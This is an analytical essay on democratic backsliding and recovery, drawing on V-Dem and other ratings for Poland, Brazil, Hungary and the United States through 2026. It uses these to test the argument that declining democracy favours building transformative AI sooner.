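Breakdown is often temporary. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) searched the years from 1900 to 2022 for declines that led directly into a recovery. V-Dem now calls these episodes U-turns. To count, the recovery must start within five years of the decline ending. In some U-turns the recovery starts before democracy has broken down, and in others it starts afterwards.

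Over the last 30 years, 54 percent of democracies that broke down later regained democracy, according to the V-Dem Institute. In successful cases, the decline stopped about four years after it began, and the country had reversed it after about six. That is roughly one electoral cycle, which would make sense if voters usually reverse the decline by voting the government out.

Of the 49 democracies whose declines since 1994 have a known outcome, eight never broke down and about 22 broke down but soon recovered. So about 60 percent kept their democracy or soon regained it. The V-Dem Institute calls the share that break down the "fatality rate", but the term is a poor fit because about half of the democracies that broke down recovered.

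The five-year rule also leaves out slow recoveries. Chile lost its democracy in a coup in 1973 and regained it in 1990, but the dictatorship lasted too long for the recovery to count as a U-turn. Over twenty years or more, the share of broken democracies that recover must be higher than 54 percent.

Recovery does seem to become less likely the longer a decline lasts. The V-Dem Institute found no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, that had broken down and regained its former level after a decline of more than ten years. By then, a ruling party has usually had time to fill the courts, the election authority and the civil service with its own people. However, this pattern is based on few countries, and long declines are by definition the ones that earlier efforts failed to stop.

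A more serious objection is that many recoveries do not last. By one count, nearly 90 percent of the countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 did not keep their recovered level of democracy for five years. Even a short period of autocratization can leave repressive laws that the next government finds hard to repeal, or convenient to keep. CSIS's *Hungary After Orbán* also concludes that comparatively few countries have completed a U-turn.

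A country's score can slip while its elections remain free, so failing to hold a level doesn't necessarily mean breaking down again. The objection is still a good reason not to treat a recovery as permanent. Many of these countries seem to move back and forth across the line, so their position in any particular year is partly luck.

V-Dem listed ten countries as being in U-turns at the end of 2025. The table shows how much each had gained on the Liberal Democracy Index since its recovery began and what had happened to its democracy.

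| Country | Gain | What happened to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 0.29 | broke down and returned |
| Poland | 0.23 | declined without breaking down |
| Thailand | 0.21 | autocracy throughout |
| Guatemala | 0.19 | declined without breaking down |
| Brazil | 0.16 | declined without breaking down |
| Bolivia | 0.14 | broke down and returned |
| Lesotho | 0.14 | declined without breaking down |
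| Botswana | 0.08 | declined without breaking down |
| Zambia | 0.07 | broke down, returned and was lost again |
| Benin | 0.05 | broke down and has not returned |

Three of the ten countries on the list were autocracies when V-Dem compiled it, so the list is less encouraging than it looks. Thailand has held elections again since its military dictatorship, but in 2024 its Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the latest election.

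Nord and colleagues single out Zambia as a warning. It had become an autocracy by 2013 and grew more repressive under President Edgar Lungu. Hakainde Hichilema defeated Lungu in 2021, and by 2022 V-Dem classified the country as a democracy again. Hichilema's government then put new pressure on the media and free speech, and in 2025 Zambia fell just below the threshold for democracy. It stays on the list only because V-Dem does not record another breakdown until a country holds its first national election as an autocracy.

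Three other countries left the list in 2025 after their recoveries stopped. Ecuador is losing its gains under a government that has responded to organised crime with force. Tunisia's recovery was only technical, because its president had restored elections designed to confirm his own power. The Maldives has kept most of its progress, although its new government has removed senior judges and pressured critics.

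### Poland and Brazil

Poland and Brazil are the two most populous democracies on the list, and in both, a broad coalition voted out the government responsible for the decline.

In Poland, the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and weakened the courts and public broadcasting over the next eight years. It lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk formed a coalition government. Poland's democracy score has since risen by 0.23, one of the largest recoveries in the world, but at the end of 2025 it was still below its 2015 level.

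The remaining damage is hard to repair by lawful means. Law and Justice changed how Poland appoints judges, and the legality of many judges' appointments is now disputed. Dismissing them all would cast doubt on their past rulings and look much like the purges the new government had promised to end. Poland's president can also veto laws. Both presidents since the 2023 election have been allies of Law and Justice, and Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto.

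These obstacles are partly a sign of a healthy democracy. A president from the opposing camp who can block the government is the kind of check that liberal democracy is supposed to have. In this case the check protects the results of backsliding, because a large part of the country still supports the party responsible for it.

Brazil's decline was shorter. V-Dem dates its start to the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 and finds that it sped up after Jair Bolsonaro's election in 2018. Bolsonaro attacked the press and tried to discredit the courts and the voting system. In 2022, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated him with the support of nine parties. The courts later barred Bolsonaro from office for abuse of power and convicted him of attempting a coup.

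The V-Dem Institute credits Brazil's recovery to its independent election authority and civil society groups, which worked to expose false claims about the election. Brazil still had independent courts and election officials when it needed them, but a second term would have given Bolsonaro four more years to replace them. V-Dem's scores stop at the end of 2025, before the 2026 elections that Nord and colleagues expected to be decisive for the recovery.

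### Hungary after sixteen years

Hungary is a much harder test, because its decline went further and lasted longer. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took office in 2010, and V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Its Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest fall of any country now autocratizing. Recovery should have been close to impossible under the V-Dem Institute's ten-year rule.

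On 12 April 2026, Hungarians voted Orbán out. The Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, took 53 percent of the party-list vote against 39 percent for Fidesz, on a record turnout of almost 80 percent. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) reports that Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. Magyar became prime minister in May.

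The opposition could win the election, but the election was not fair. Re: Russia reports that *The Economist* had calculated Tisza would need a lead of about six points to win a majority of seats, because Fidesz had redrawn the constituencies. Tisza won by almost 15 points. If it had won by four, Orbán might well have stayed in power against the wishes of most voters, and Hungary would look like a permanent autocracy today.

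Fidesz had kept an electoral system that heavily rewards the winner, and in 2026 that same system greatly magnified Tisza's victory. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the result almost mirrors the 2022 election, when Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats.

Hungary's election result fits Levitsky and Way's view that "autocracy" is too strong a word for some countries V-Dem places in that category. On Przeworski's thin definition, Hungary was a democracy on the day Orbán lost. V-Dem's label was still a fair description of a contest in which one side started six points behind. The lesson for the debate on AI is that an electoral autocracy may still be reversible, more so than an autocracy without elections.

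Magyar has moved quickly. Gizińska, in *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, describes the largest change to Hungary's constitutional system since 2011. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past terms, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. In July, it ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen. It also restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, and four of the 15 judges, including the court's president, lost their seats.

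Other changes clearly return power to independent bodies. Constitutional judges can again choose their own president and review budget and tax laws in full. Parliament has shortened the list of subjects that require a two-thirds vote, which Fidesz had lengthened so that its policies would survive an election defeat. A new office is trying to recover public assets, and the government has replaced the managers of public television.

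Many of the new government's supporters are uneasy about its methods. Sulyok said he had to sign the amendment that removed him because he respected the letter of the law (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026). Two Hungarian rights groups had already objected to the draft (Reuters, *Hungary rights groups criticise legislation to oust president*, 2026). Jaraczewski considers removing the president and the head of the Constitutional Court dangerous but necessary (*Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, 2026).

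The worry is that if a party with two-thirds of the seats may dismiss a president and judges it distrusts, the next party with two-thirds may do the same, and Hungary's electoral system easily produces such majorities. A new twelve-year limit for members of parliament counts past service, so it will keep many current Fidesz members from standing again. The limit applies to every party but affects Fidesz most, because Fidesz has just spent sixteen years in power.

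But the cautious alternative also has drawbacks, as Poland shows. If the government had left every Fidesz appointee in place, a council staffed by those appointees could have vetoed its budget and dissolved parliament. Parliament's choice of the next president is a modest reason for optimism. It elected András Baka, a former chief justice whose term Orbán's government had cut short in 2011, by 140 votes to six, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Hungary's Next Steps*. Baka is a respected jurist with no political ambitions, so he is not an obvious tool for a new strongman.

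In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) judged the government's first four months favourably, while noting that few governments have had so much to repair or so much power to repair it with. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) is more cautious, because the courts and media remain compromised and the treasury is empty. If Hungary does regain its former level, it will be the clearest exception yet to the ten-year rule, though Tisza will face a harder test at the first election it might lose.

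### Five, ten and twenty years

The V-Dem Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how many democracies would break down during a wait of a given length. Forty-one democracies broke down between 1994 and 2023. If there were about 85 democracies at any one time, the average democracy had about a 1.6 percent chance of breaking down each year. The last column of the table assumes that half of the countries that break down recover five years later.

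| Length of the wait | Democracies that break down | Still autocracies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 8% |
| 10 years | 15% | 11% |
| 20 years | 28% | 17% |

These figures could be too low, because more countries have been autocratizing lately than in the 1990s. But they leave out new democracies, which would offset some of the losses. V-Dem's current list of democratizing countries includes ten that started as autocracies, and seven of those are now democracies.

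The average of 1.6 percent a year hides large differences between countries. It is almost certainly much too high for a rich democracy that has lasted several generations, and it is much too low for a democracy already in serious decline, since most of those break down. The main risk over five years is therefore in countries whose decline has already begun. Over twenty years, some countries that look healthy now will also have begun to decline, and some of today's autocracies will have recovered.

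A five-year delay can also help or hurt the same country, depending on when it starts. In Poland, delaying advanced AI from 2014 to 2019 would have handed it to a government that was weakening the courts, whereas delaying it from 2018 to 2023 would have given voters time to remove that government.

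## The United States, home of the leading AI companies

The most capable AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The American president, Congress and courts therefore have more influence over advanced AI than those of any other country. Yet the steep fall in the American democracy score in 2025 lowered V-Dem's average across countries by only 0.001.

It also matters which American institutions have weakened, because Congress, the courts and elections would all stand in the way of anyone who tried to seize power with AI's help. Congress can write laws on what the government may do with AI, and investigate whether officials obey them. Courts can block an unlawful order to a company, and voters can replace the people who gave it. V-Dem's ratings for 2025 fell steeply for Congress and slightly for the courts. Its ratings of elections stayed the same, but only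 because V-Dem doesn't update them in years without an election.

### How far the ratings fell in 2025

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell 24 percent, from 0.75 to 0.57, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. Nord and colleagues call this the largest one-year fall in American history, using data that start in 1789. In Donald Trump's first term, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 over four years. A drop similar to the latest American one took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, and about ten in Turkey under Erdoğan and in India under Narendra Modi.

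The American score is back at its level of 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act, but for different reasons. The main fault of American democracy in the early 1960s was that several states kept Black citizens from voting. In 2025 the right to vote was intact, but Congress did much less to restrain the president.

The table shows the parts of the score that changed, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

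| Part of the score | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's constraints on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| The courts' constraints on the president | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Nord and colleagues say Congress's rating fell by a third, although their own figures give 29 percent. The drop left the rating at its lowest in over a hundred years. V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. In 2025 Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. His administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and he fired the inspectors general, who look for wrongdoing inside the government, at 17 or more agencies.

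The courts held up better. Four federal judges ruled against Trump's orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents. The Supreme Court also ruled against his tariffs, but he then imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. After a court strikes down an order, usually only Congress can stop a president from trying again another way.

Other raters saw a much smaller change. Freedom House lowered the American score by only three points out of 100, and the EIU gave the country 7.65 out of ten, 0.35 points short of a full democracy.

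V-Dem's score might have been even lower if 2025 had been an election year. Ratings of election quality make up a large part of the index, and they still described the 2024 elections, which V-Dem's experts considered free and fair. Since those ratings were already good, well-run midterms in 2026 could hardly raise them, but badly run ones could lower them a great deal.

### A partial rebound in 2026

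Bright Line Watch surveys its experts several times a year, so it can detect changes that yearly ratings miss. According to its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the experts' average rating of US democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. The rating had regained half of that loss by July 2026, when 568 political scientists took part and the average was 60.

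A rating of 60 is still poor, about as low as the worst rating of Trump's first term and lower than any under Joe Biden. The same experts had recently rated Mexico 60, Poland 63, Britain 83 and Canada 88.

Despite the rebound, both the experts and V-Dem saw a large decline over 2025 as a whole. By the survey that ended in January 2026, the experts' rating had regained five of those seven points but was still nine points lower than in November 2024. Over roughly the same time, V-Dem's score fell by 18 points on the same scale, twice as much.

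The experts are known to predict too many bad events, so these ratings may be too low. But that bias cannot easily explain why the ratings rose, because equal pessimism in every survey would have lowered them all by the same amount.

Forecasters doubted that the improvement would last. In the summer, users of the prediction platform Metaculus expected the experts' rating to fall to a new low of 51 by the end of the year. Two AI forecasting systems each predicted 56. All these forecasts came before the midterms.

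Bright Line Watch also asked the experts what kind of system the country now has. Fifty-five percent chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on those in power, and 41 percent chose unfair elections with weak checks. Only 3 percent thought checks were still strong. The experts largely agreed that restraints on the president had weakened, and disagreed mainly about whether elections were fair.

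The group also keeps a list of possible abuses and other threats to democracy, and Metaculus users forecast whether they will happen. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events listed for 2025 and 2026 had happened. For example, the president had granted pardons or shorter sentences to at least ten people connected to him. The White House had directed agencies to target at least three of his prominent critics, and a federal court had held part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling.

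The figure of 11 is hard to interpret because the list mixes abuses of power with other events, such as violence by private individuals against judges or legislators and a former vice admiral's run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Four of the events had happened before the list went public in December 2025, so the count is more a record of what went wrong than a test of anyone's predictions. Forecasters expect most of the same abuses to recur in 2027 and 2028, which is a more useful result than the count.

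The experts expect American democracy to rate 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins. Party loyalty alone does not explain this gap, since they expect 67 under a Republican whom Trump has not endorsed. The 23-point gap is larger than the whole 14-point fall from 67 to 53. If the experts are right, which of these presidents is in office when advanced AI arrives matters more than whether it arrives a few years earlier or later.

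### The November 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first national elections since V-Dem's downgrade, and many observers expected trouble. The day before the vote, *USA* (2026), from the worldwide civil society alliance CIVICUS, described an uneven contest. The Supreme Court had weakened the Voting Rights Act, which allowed more aggressive gerrymandering (drawing districts to favour one party). The federal government had collected voter data, run error-prone citizenship checks and tried to restrict postal voting. Election workers had faced threats, armed agents had questioned voters, and the government had invited no international observers.

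Republicans in Texas redrew their districts to favour their own party, and Democrats in California then did the same. Only 4 percent of Bright Line Watch's experts thought that American districts gave no party a systematic advantage. But 94 percent expected an accurate vote count in their own state, and 82 percent expected one nationwide. The specialists surveyed in October for *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (Rakich, 2026) thought that federal agents might disrupt voting, but doubted that anyone would succeed in overturning a result.

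The president's party then lost both chambers of Congress in the midterms. Three days after the vote, with some races still undecided, Langfitt (2026) reported in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* that political scientists had told National Public Radio they saw American democracy as one of the winners.

Of the 7,692 voters in a Pew Research Center survey taken between 9 and 15 November, 94 percent thought the midterm elections were run well in their own community and 83 percent thought so of the whole country (*Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide*, 2026). Voters who had backed the losing party were less satisfied.

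| Share of voters who agreed | Voted for a Democrat | Voted for a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| The elections went well nationwide | 97% | 63% |
| Confident in the count of ballots cast at polling places | 97% | 76% |
| Confident in the count of postal ballots | 94% | 44% |
| Confident in the count of their own ballot | 98% | 81% |

Low trust in postal ballots is an old problem. Only 41 percent of Republican voters trusted the postal count after the 2022 midterms. Losing voters usually trust elections less, but Republicans trusted the postal count slightly more after losing than they had four years earlier.

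A survey of people who voted cannot measure how many others stayed away out of fear or found they were no longer registered. An opposition victory also doesn't show that an election was fair. Hungary's opposition won in April 2026 although it started about six points behind, and the Democrats may have had enough support to win despite obstacles that would have made them lose in a closer year.

Whatever advantages the governing party had given itself were not enough to keep it in control of Congress in the midterms. But Trump remains president until January 2029, so the midterms did not test whether he or a chosen successor would leave the White House after losing. The next presidential election, in November 2028, will be the first test of that since 2020, when Trump refused to accept defeat and his supporters later stormed the Capitol.

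The new Congress takes office in January 2027 and can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse to fund programmes, but Trump can veto its bills. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports that 80 percent of Americans expected him to fail to get his programmes through Congress. Americans were more likely to worry that Democrats would focus too much on investigating the administration (67 percent) than too little (31 percent).

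### Why the raters disagree

Much of the disagreement about the United States is over how to judge a legislature that has power but rarely uses it. Congress kept most of its legal powers in 2025, but its Republican majority rarely used them against a Republican president. V-Dem asks its experts whether the legislature would investigate the executive in practice, so they recorded a severe loss. Someone who judged Congress by its legal powers alone would see a smaller loss.

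The change of majority should help settle this. If V-Dem's rating of Congress recovers in 2027, most of the drop came from who held the majority. If officials ignore the new Congress's demands and keep spending money without its approval, the institution itself has weakened. V-Dem's next report will be too early to show which is true, because it covers 2026, when the old Congress sat all year.

Some losses will remain whichever party is in power. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had stopped presidents from dismissing the leaders of independent agencies. Nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts considered the ruling a threat to democracy. Future presidents will inherit this power to dismiss agency leaders, and it may extend to agencies that one day regulate AI. However, the Court set a limit in *Trump v. Cook*, ruling against Trump's attempt to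 remove a Federal Reserve governor.

Differences in scoring add to the gap between Freedom House and V-Dem. A three-point fall at Freedom House could mean that just three of its 25 indicators dropped by one step, whereas V-Dem's formula heavily penalises the loss of checks on power. V-Dem's approach seems more useful for the debate on AI, because a president who faces no resistance from Congress could make major decisions about AI long before the next election. But the size of the one-year fall in V-Dem's US score partly reflects a party majority that voters have since removed.

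Scholars also disagree about how to classify the United States. According to Nord and colleagues, Steven Levitsky now thinks it has some type of authoritarian government. He spent years arguing that others had exaggerated the decline of democracy, so his view is hard to dismiss as habitual pessimism. It is also consistent with the midterms, because competitive authoritarianism, the term he and Way made popular, describes a system with real elections that favour the people in power. The midterms do count against the stronger claim that Americans can no longer vote their government out.

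### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US executive branch came into direct conflict with Anthropic, a leading AI company. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

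On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government cited national security, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Presumably it feared that a supplier who objected to an operation could change or withhold the software partway through. Hegseth also accused the company of seeking a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

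Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation before that court was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and thought officials were punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the administration's position in the negotiations (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*).

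On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning. A company that alleges retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The majority accepted that Anthropic had proved the first two but not the third, because the department had kept working with Anthropic even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term.

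Judge Karen Henderson dissented on a different ground. She thought the law did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation.

The majority's timeline is good evidence that officials were not punishing Anthropic for its general views, which they had tolerated for two years. It is weaker evidence against the explanation accepted in California, because Anthropic rejected the term and publicly criticised the government's demand at almost the same time, and either could have provoked Hegseth. The scale of the response is a better clue. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the department also barred its contractors from using Claude in its systems. The government would answer that risky software is just as dangerous when a contractor installs it.

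Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

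People who care about democracy could reasonably take either side. Voters elected the president, not Anthropic, so letting a private company decide what the armed forces may do is uncomfortable. But one of the uses that Anthropic refused was mass surveillance of Americans, which a government could turn against the voters who are supposed to control it. The department promised to stay within the law, but that promise offers only as much protection as the law does, and V-Dem rated Congress's constraints on the president in 2025 as the weakest in over a century. The new Congress could pass limits on military AI that would bind the government whichever company supplied the models, but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

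## The argument that backsliding favours earlier AI, premise by premise

The argument for building advanced AI sooner because governments are getting worse has five premises:

1. Democracy has declined worldwide since its peak in the 2000s or early 2010s.
2. It will keep declining if people delay transformative AI.
3. Where institutions are weaker, the people who direct AI will have worse values or motives.
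4. The date when transformative AI arrives settles whose values last.
5. The harm from locking in worse institutions is greater than the benefit of the delay, such as safer AI.

If all five premises are true, people who care about the long-term future should want transformative AI sooner. The past decline in democracy is fairly well established, although it is small in the average country and expert bias may explain part of it. The other premises are mostly predictions and have much less evidence. For example, one premise is that AI's arrival date determines whose values last, which depends on whether AI would preserve existing institutions or weaken them first.

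### Arguments for a democratic lead

Parts of this argument appear in published work, but the full version is a reconstruction. Most people who want democracies to build AI quickly compare democracies with China, whereas this argument compares today's democracies with weaker ones in the future.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give its owners complete military dominance. A lead of a couple of years might let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before they could be used. A dictator with superintelligence could also rule indefinitely, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup or a revolt. This is close to the premise that AI's arrival determines whose values last. But Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be ahead partly so that it has time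 to slow down. It could use six months of a two-year lead to make its AI safer at the most dangerous stage, but a two-month lead would leave no time to spare.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the countries that build the best AI will shape the rules for its use, so democracies must lead. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would have to tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs.

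Anthropic would profit from these measures, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. Its argument is also about who is ahead, and a democracy could still be ahead if advanced AI came later. Export controls slow Chinese AI without making American AI arrive sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes him as accepting every defensive use of AI "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

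Amodei adds, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that existing law is not fully equipped to stop powerful AI from becoming a tool of autocracy, even in democracies, and that Congress can take several years to act. These points count against moving fast, because the sooner powerful AI arrives, the fewer of the protections he wants will be ready.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, comes closest to claiming that governments will be worse if advanced AI arrives later. It argues that authoritarian countries will probably control more of the future if AI takes longer, because Chinese companies would have more time to overtake American ones and to make advanced chips at home. The quality of government in democracies plays no part in this argument.

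Forethought also gives reasons to prefer a later date. AI would probably improve more gradually, so institutions would have more warning of new dangers, and a small group would be less likely to seize power before anyone could react.

### Eight more years of decline

The premise that democracy will keep declining is the easiest to quantify. The table extends V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in a straight line, using the average yearly fall from each peak to 2025. It covers an eight-year delay, the length of two American presidential terms.

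| Each country counts | Fall per year since the peak | Further fall in eight years | LDI in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| by population | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| by GDP | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

These losses matter, since the population-weighted average would fall by about a sixth. But the United States' score fell by 0.18 in 2025 alone, more than twice as much as even the GDP-weighted average would fall in eight years.

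Straight-line extrapolation would also have predicted democracy poorly in the past. The population-weighted average rose from about 0.27 in 1978 to 0.39 in 2003. Continuing that trend would have taken it to about 0.50 by 2025, but it fell back to 0.27.

Measuring from the peak builds a decline into the forecast, since any later year must be lower. Someone who measured the same average from 1978 would find no change and predict none. The peak is a reasonable place to start if something lasting changed in the 2000s, such as the spread of social media or the end of pressure from richer democracies, but not if democracy rises and falls over several decades.

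Some of the GDP-weighted fall also comes from the drop in the United States' score in 2025. The country produces about 15 to 26 percent of world output, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences, so its drop lowered the GDP-weighted average by 0.03 to 0.05. A full recovery in the American score would alone offset roughly half of the projected eight-year loss.

The decline could also slow because closed autocracies, which lack free elections and independent courts, already score too low to fall much further. They contain 28 percent of the world's people. And many declining democracies recover, often within about six years.

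But the projection could also be too optimistic. Several democracies have only just begun to decline, and most such declines have ended in breakdown. As the number of autocracies grows, their governments can support one another against foreign pressure and domestic protest.

A straight-line projection leaves out any effect of the delay itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways an AI pause could backfire, several of which would harm democracy. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. If the pause exempted national security, AI work would move into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater danger of an AI-assisted coup.

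How serious these dangers are depends on the kind of pause. A worldwide ban would need inspectors, penalties and some way to stop secret projects. A company that used up its lead to do more safety work would need none of these, and its pause would end when a competitor caught up. Bostrom notes that leads are currently a matter of months. At the GDP-weighted rate, six months of ordinary backsliding would lower the LDI by about 0.004, far too little to determine whether such a pause is worthwhile.

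Bostrom's calculations generally favour building superintelligence fairly soon, often with a short pause at the end, but they count only the interests of people alive today. They therefore don't directly support an argument about lock-in, which would mostly affect people not yet born. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises this restriction and Bostrom's failure to discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

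If people's consent to advanced AI matters, then backsliding matters too, because people need a free press and a free vote to make an informed choice and be able to refuse. But V-Dem counts 74 percent of people as already living in autocracies. Most people therefore could not give such consent today, and building AI sooner would not help them give it.

### Institutions and values

The premise that weaker institutions mean worse values goes beyond what the democracy indices measure. V-Dem measures whether judges can restrain a president and whether newspapers can criticise one, but not what citizens want, what their leaders intend, or what the head of an AI company believes.

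Citizens can keep democratic values while their government becomes less democratic. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary's LDI fell further than that of any other country now autocratizing, yet Hungarians voted him out in 2026. Some voters were probably angrier about prices and corruption than about the courts, but the fall in the LDI was still a poor guide to what Hungarians would accept.

Weak institutions may still lead to worse rulers. Forethought suggests that when a handful of people hold nearly all power, they will probably be amoral or malevolent, because such people are more likely to seek and win it. This is plausible for a dictatorship or a coup, but it is much less clear that a fall in the world average from 0.38 to 0.31 would change who directs AI.

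Aschenbrenner offers a better reason to care about institutions. He supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he denies that his concern is simply that "our values are better". In a free society, people can discover mistakes, argue about them and replace the leaders who made them. On this view, a fall in the LDI is bad in itself because the index measures many of the things that let people correct mistakes, and the argument for earlier AI would no longer need a link between institutions and private values.

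Anyone who values correcting mistakes should also be wary of lock-in under a good government. Today's democracies have surely made moral mistakes they haven't noticed yet. If advanced AI is likely to freeze whatever institutions exist when it arrives, preventing the freeze makes more sense than hurrying so that it happens in a slightly better year.

Values might also worsen during a delay, even if institutions stay the same. A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019), an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, raised this possibility. They had once hoped that humanity could postpone superintelligence for centuries if necessary and use the time to work out its values. Rapid cultural change in the United States and their father's warnings about China's Cultural Revolution made that hope seem naive. A society caught up in such a movement might abandon the delay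 and build its own values into a superintelligence as soon as possible, even if this was less safe.

Another participant replied that long-term trends tend to resume. On this view, societies have abolished slavery and adopted policies against racism and war as they have grown richer, and a few bad years do not undo this. The first participant answered that a return to the trend would come too late if a superintelligence had already locked in the values of the bad years. The second participant conceded that this was plausible and important, but doubted that humanity would ever attempt such a long delay.

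This is the most convincing version of the claim that waiting is politically dangerous. The danger grows with every year of waiting, even if democracy doesn't decline on average. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that a fanatical government takes power somewhere important and breaks the delay. The chance of this happening at least once is about 8 percent over eight years and about 63 percent over a hundred.

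The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. But the calculation suggests that political instability is a stronger objection to a century-long delay than to a delay of a few years. The participant who raised the problem still thought a long delay might be worth pursuing, because faster routes to safe AI looked even less promising.

### Which governments matter

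The world's average level of democracy matters to this argument only if many countries will share control of advanced AI. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies working at the frontier. If that remains true, democratic decline in Burkina Faso or El Salvador badly harms the people who live there but has almost no effect on who controls advanced AI.

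China has been a closed autocracy throughout the worldwide decline. Its LDI was close to zero in 2000 and still is, so it could hardly fall further. Among the countries that matter most, the claim that democracy is declining therefore depends on the United States.

The American score has moved in jumps, and both of its large recent falls came under Donald Trump. These changes depend heavily on who holds the presidency and Congress, so the worldwide trend since 2000 is a poor predictor of the score in 2033.

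Other democracies would have some influence. Anthropic points out that the supply chain for advanced chips depends on companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments could set conditions on what they sell. If no country gained a decisive strategic advantage, many more governments would influence what followed, and the wider averages would matter again.

Because so few countries are in contention, a change in which one leads would have a much larger effect than ordinary backsliding. Suppose the United States scores 0.57 and China 0.05. Each percentage point of probability of leading that shifts from the United States to China lowers the leading country's expected score by about 0.005. A shift of only about 13 percentage points would match the projected eight-year fall of 0.07 in the GDP-weighted average.

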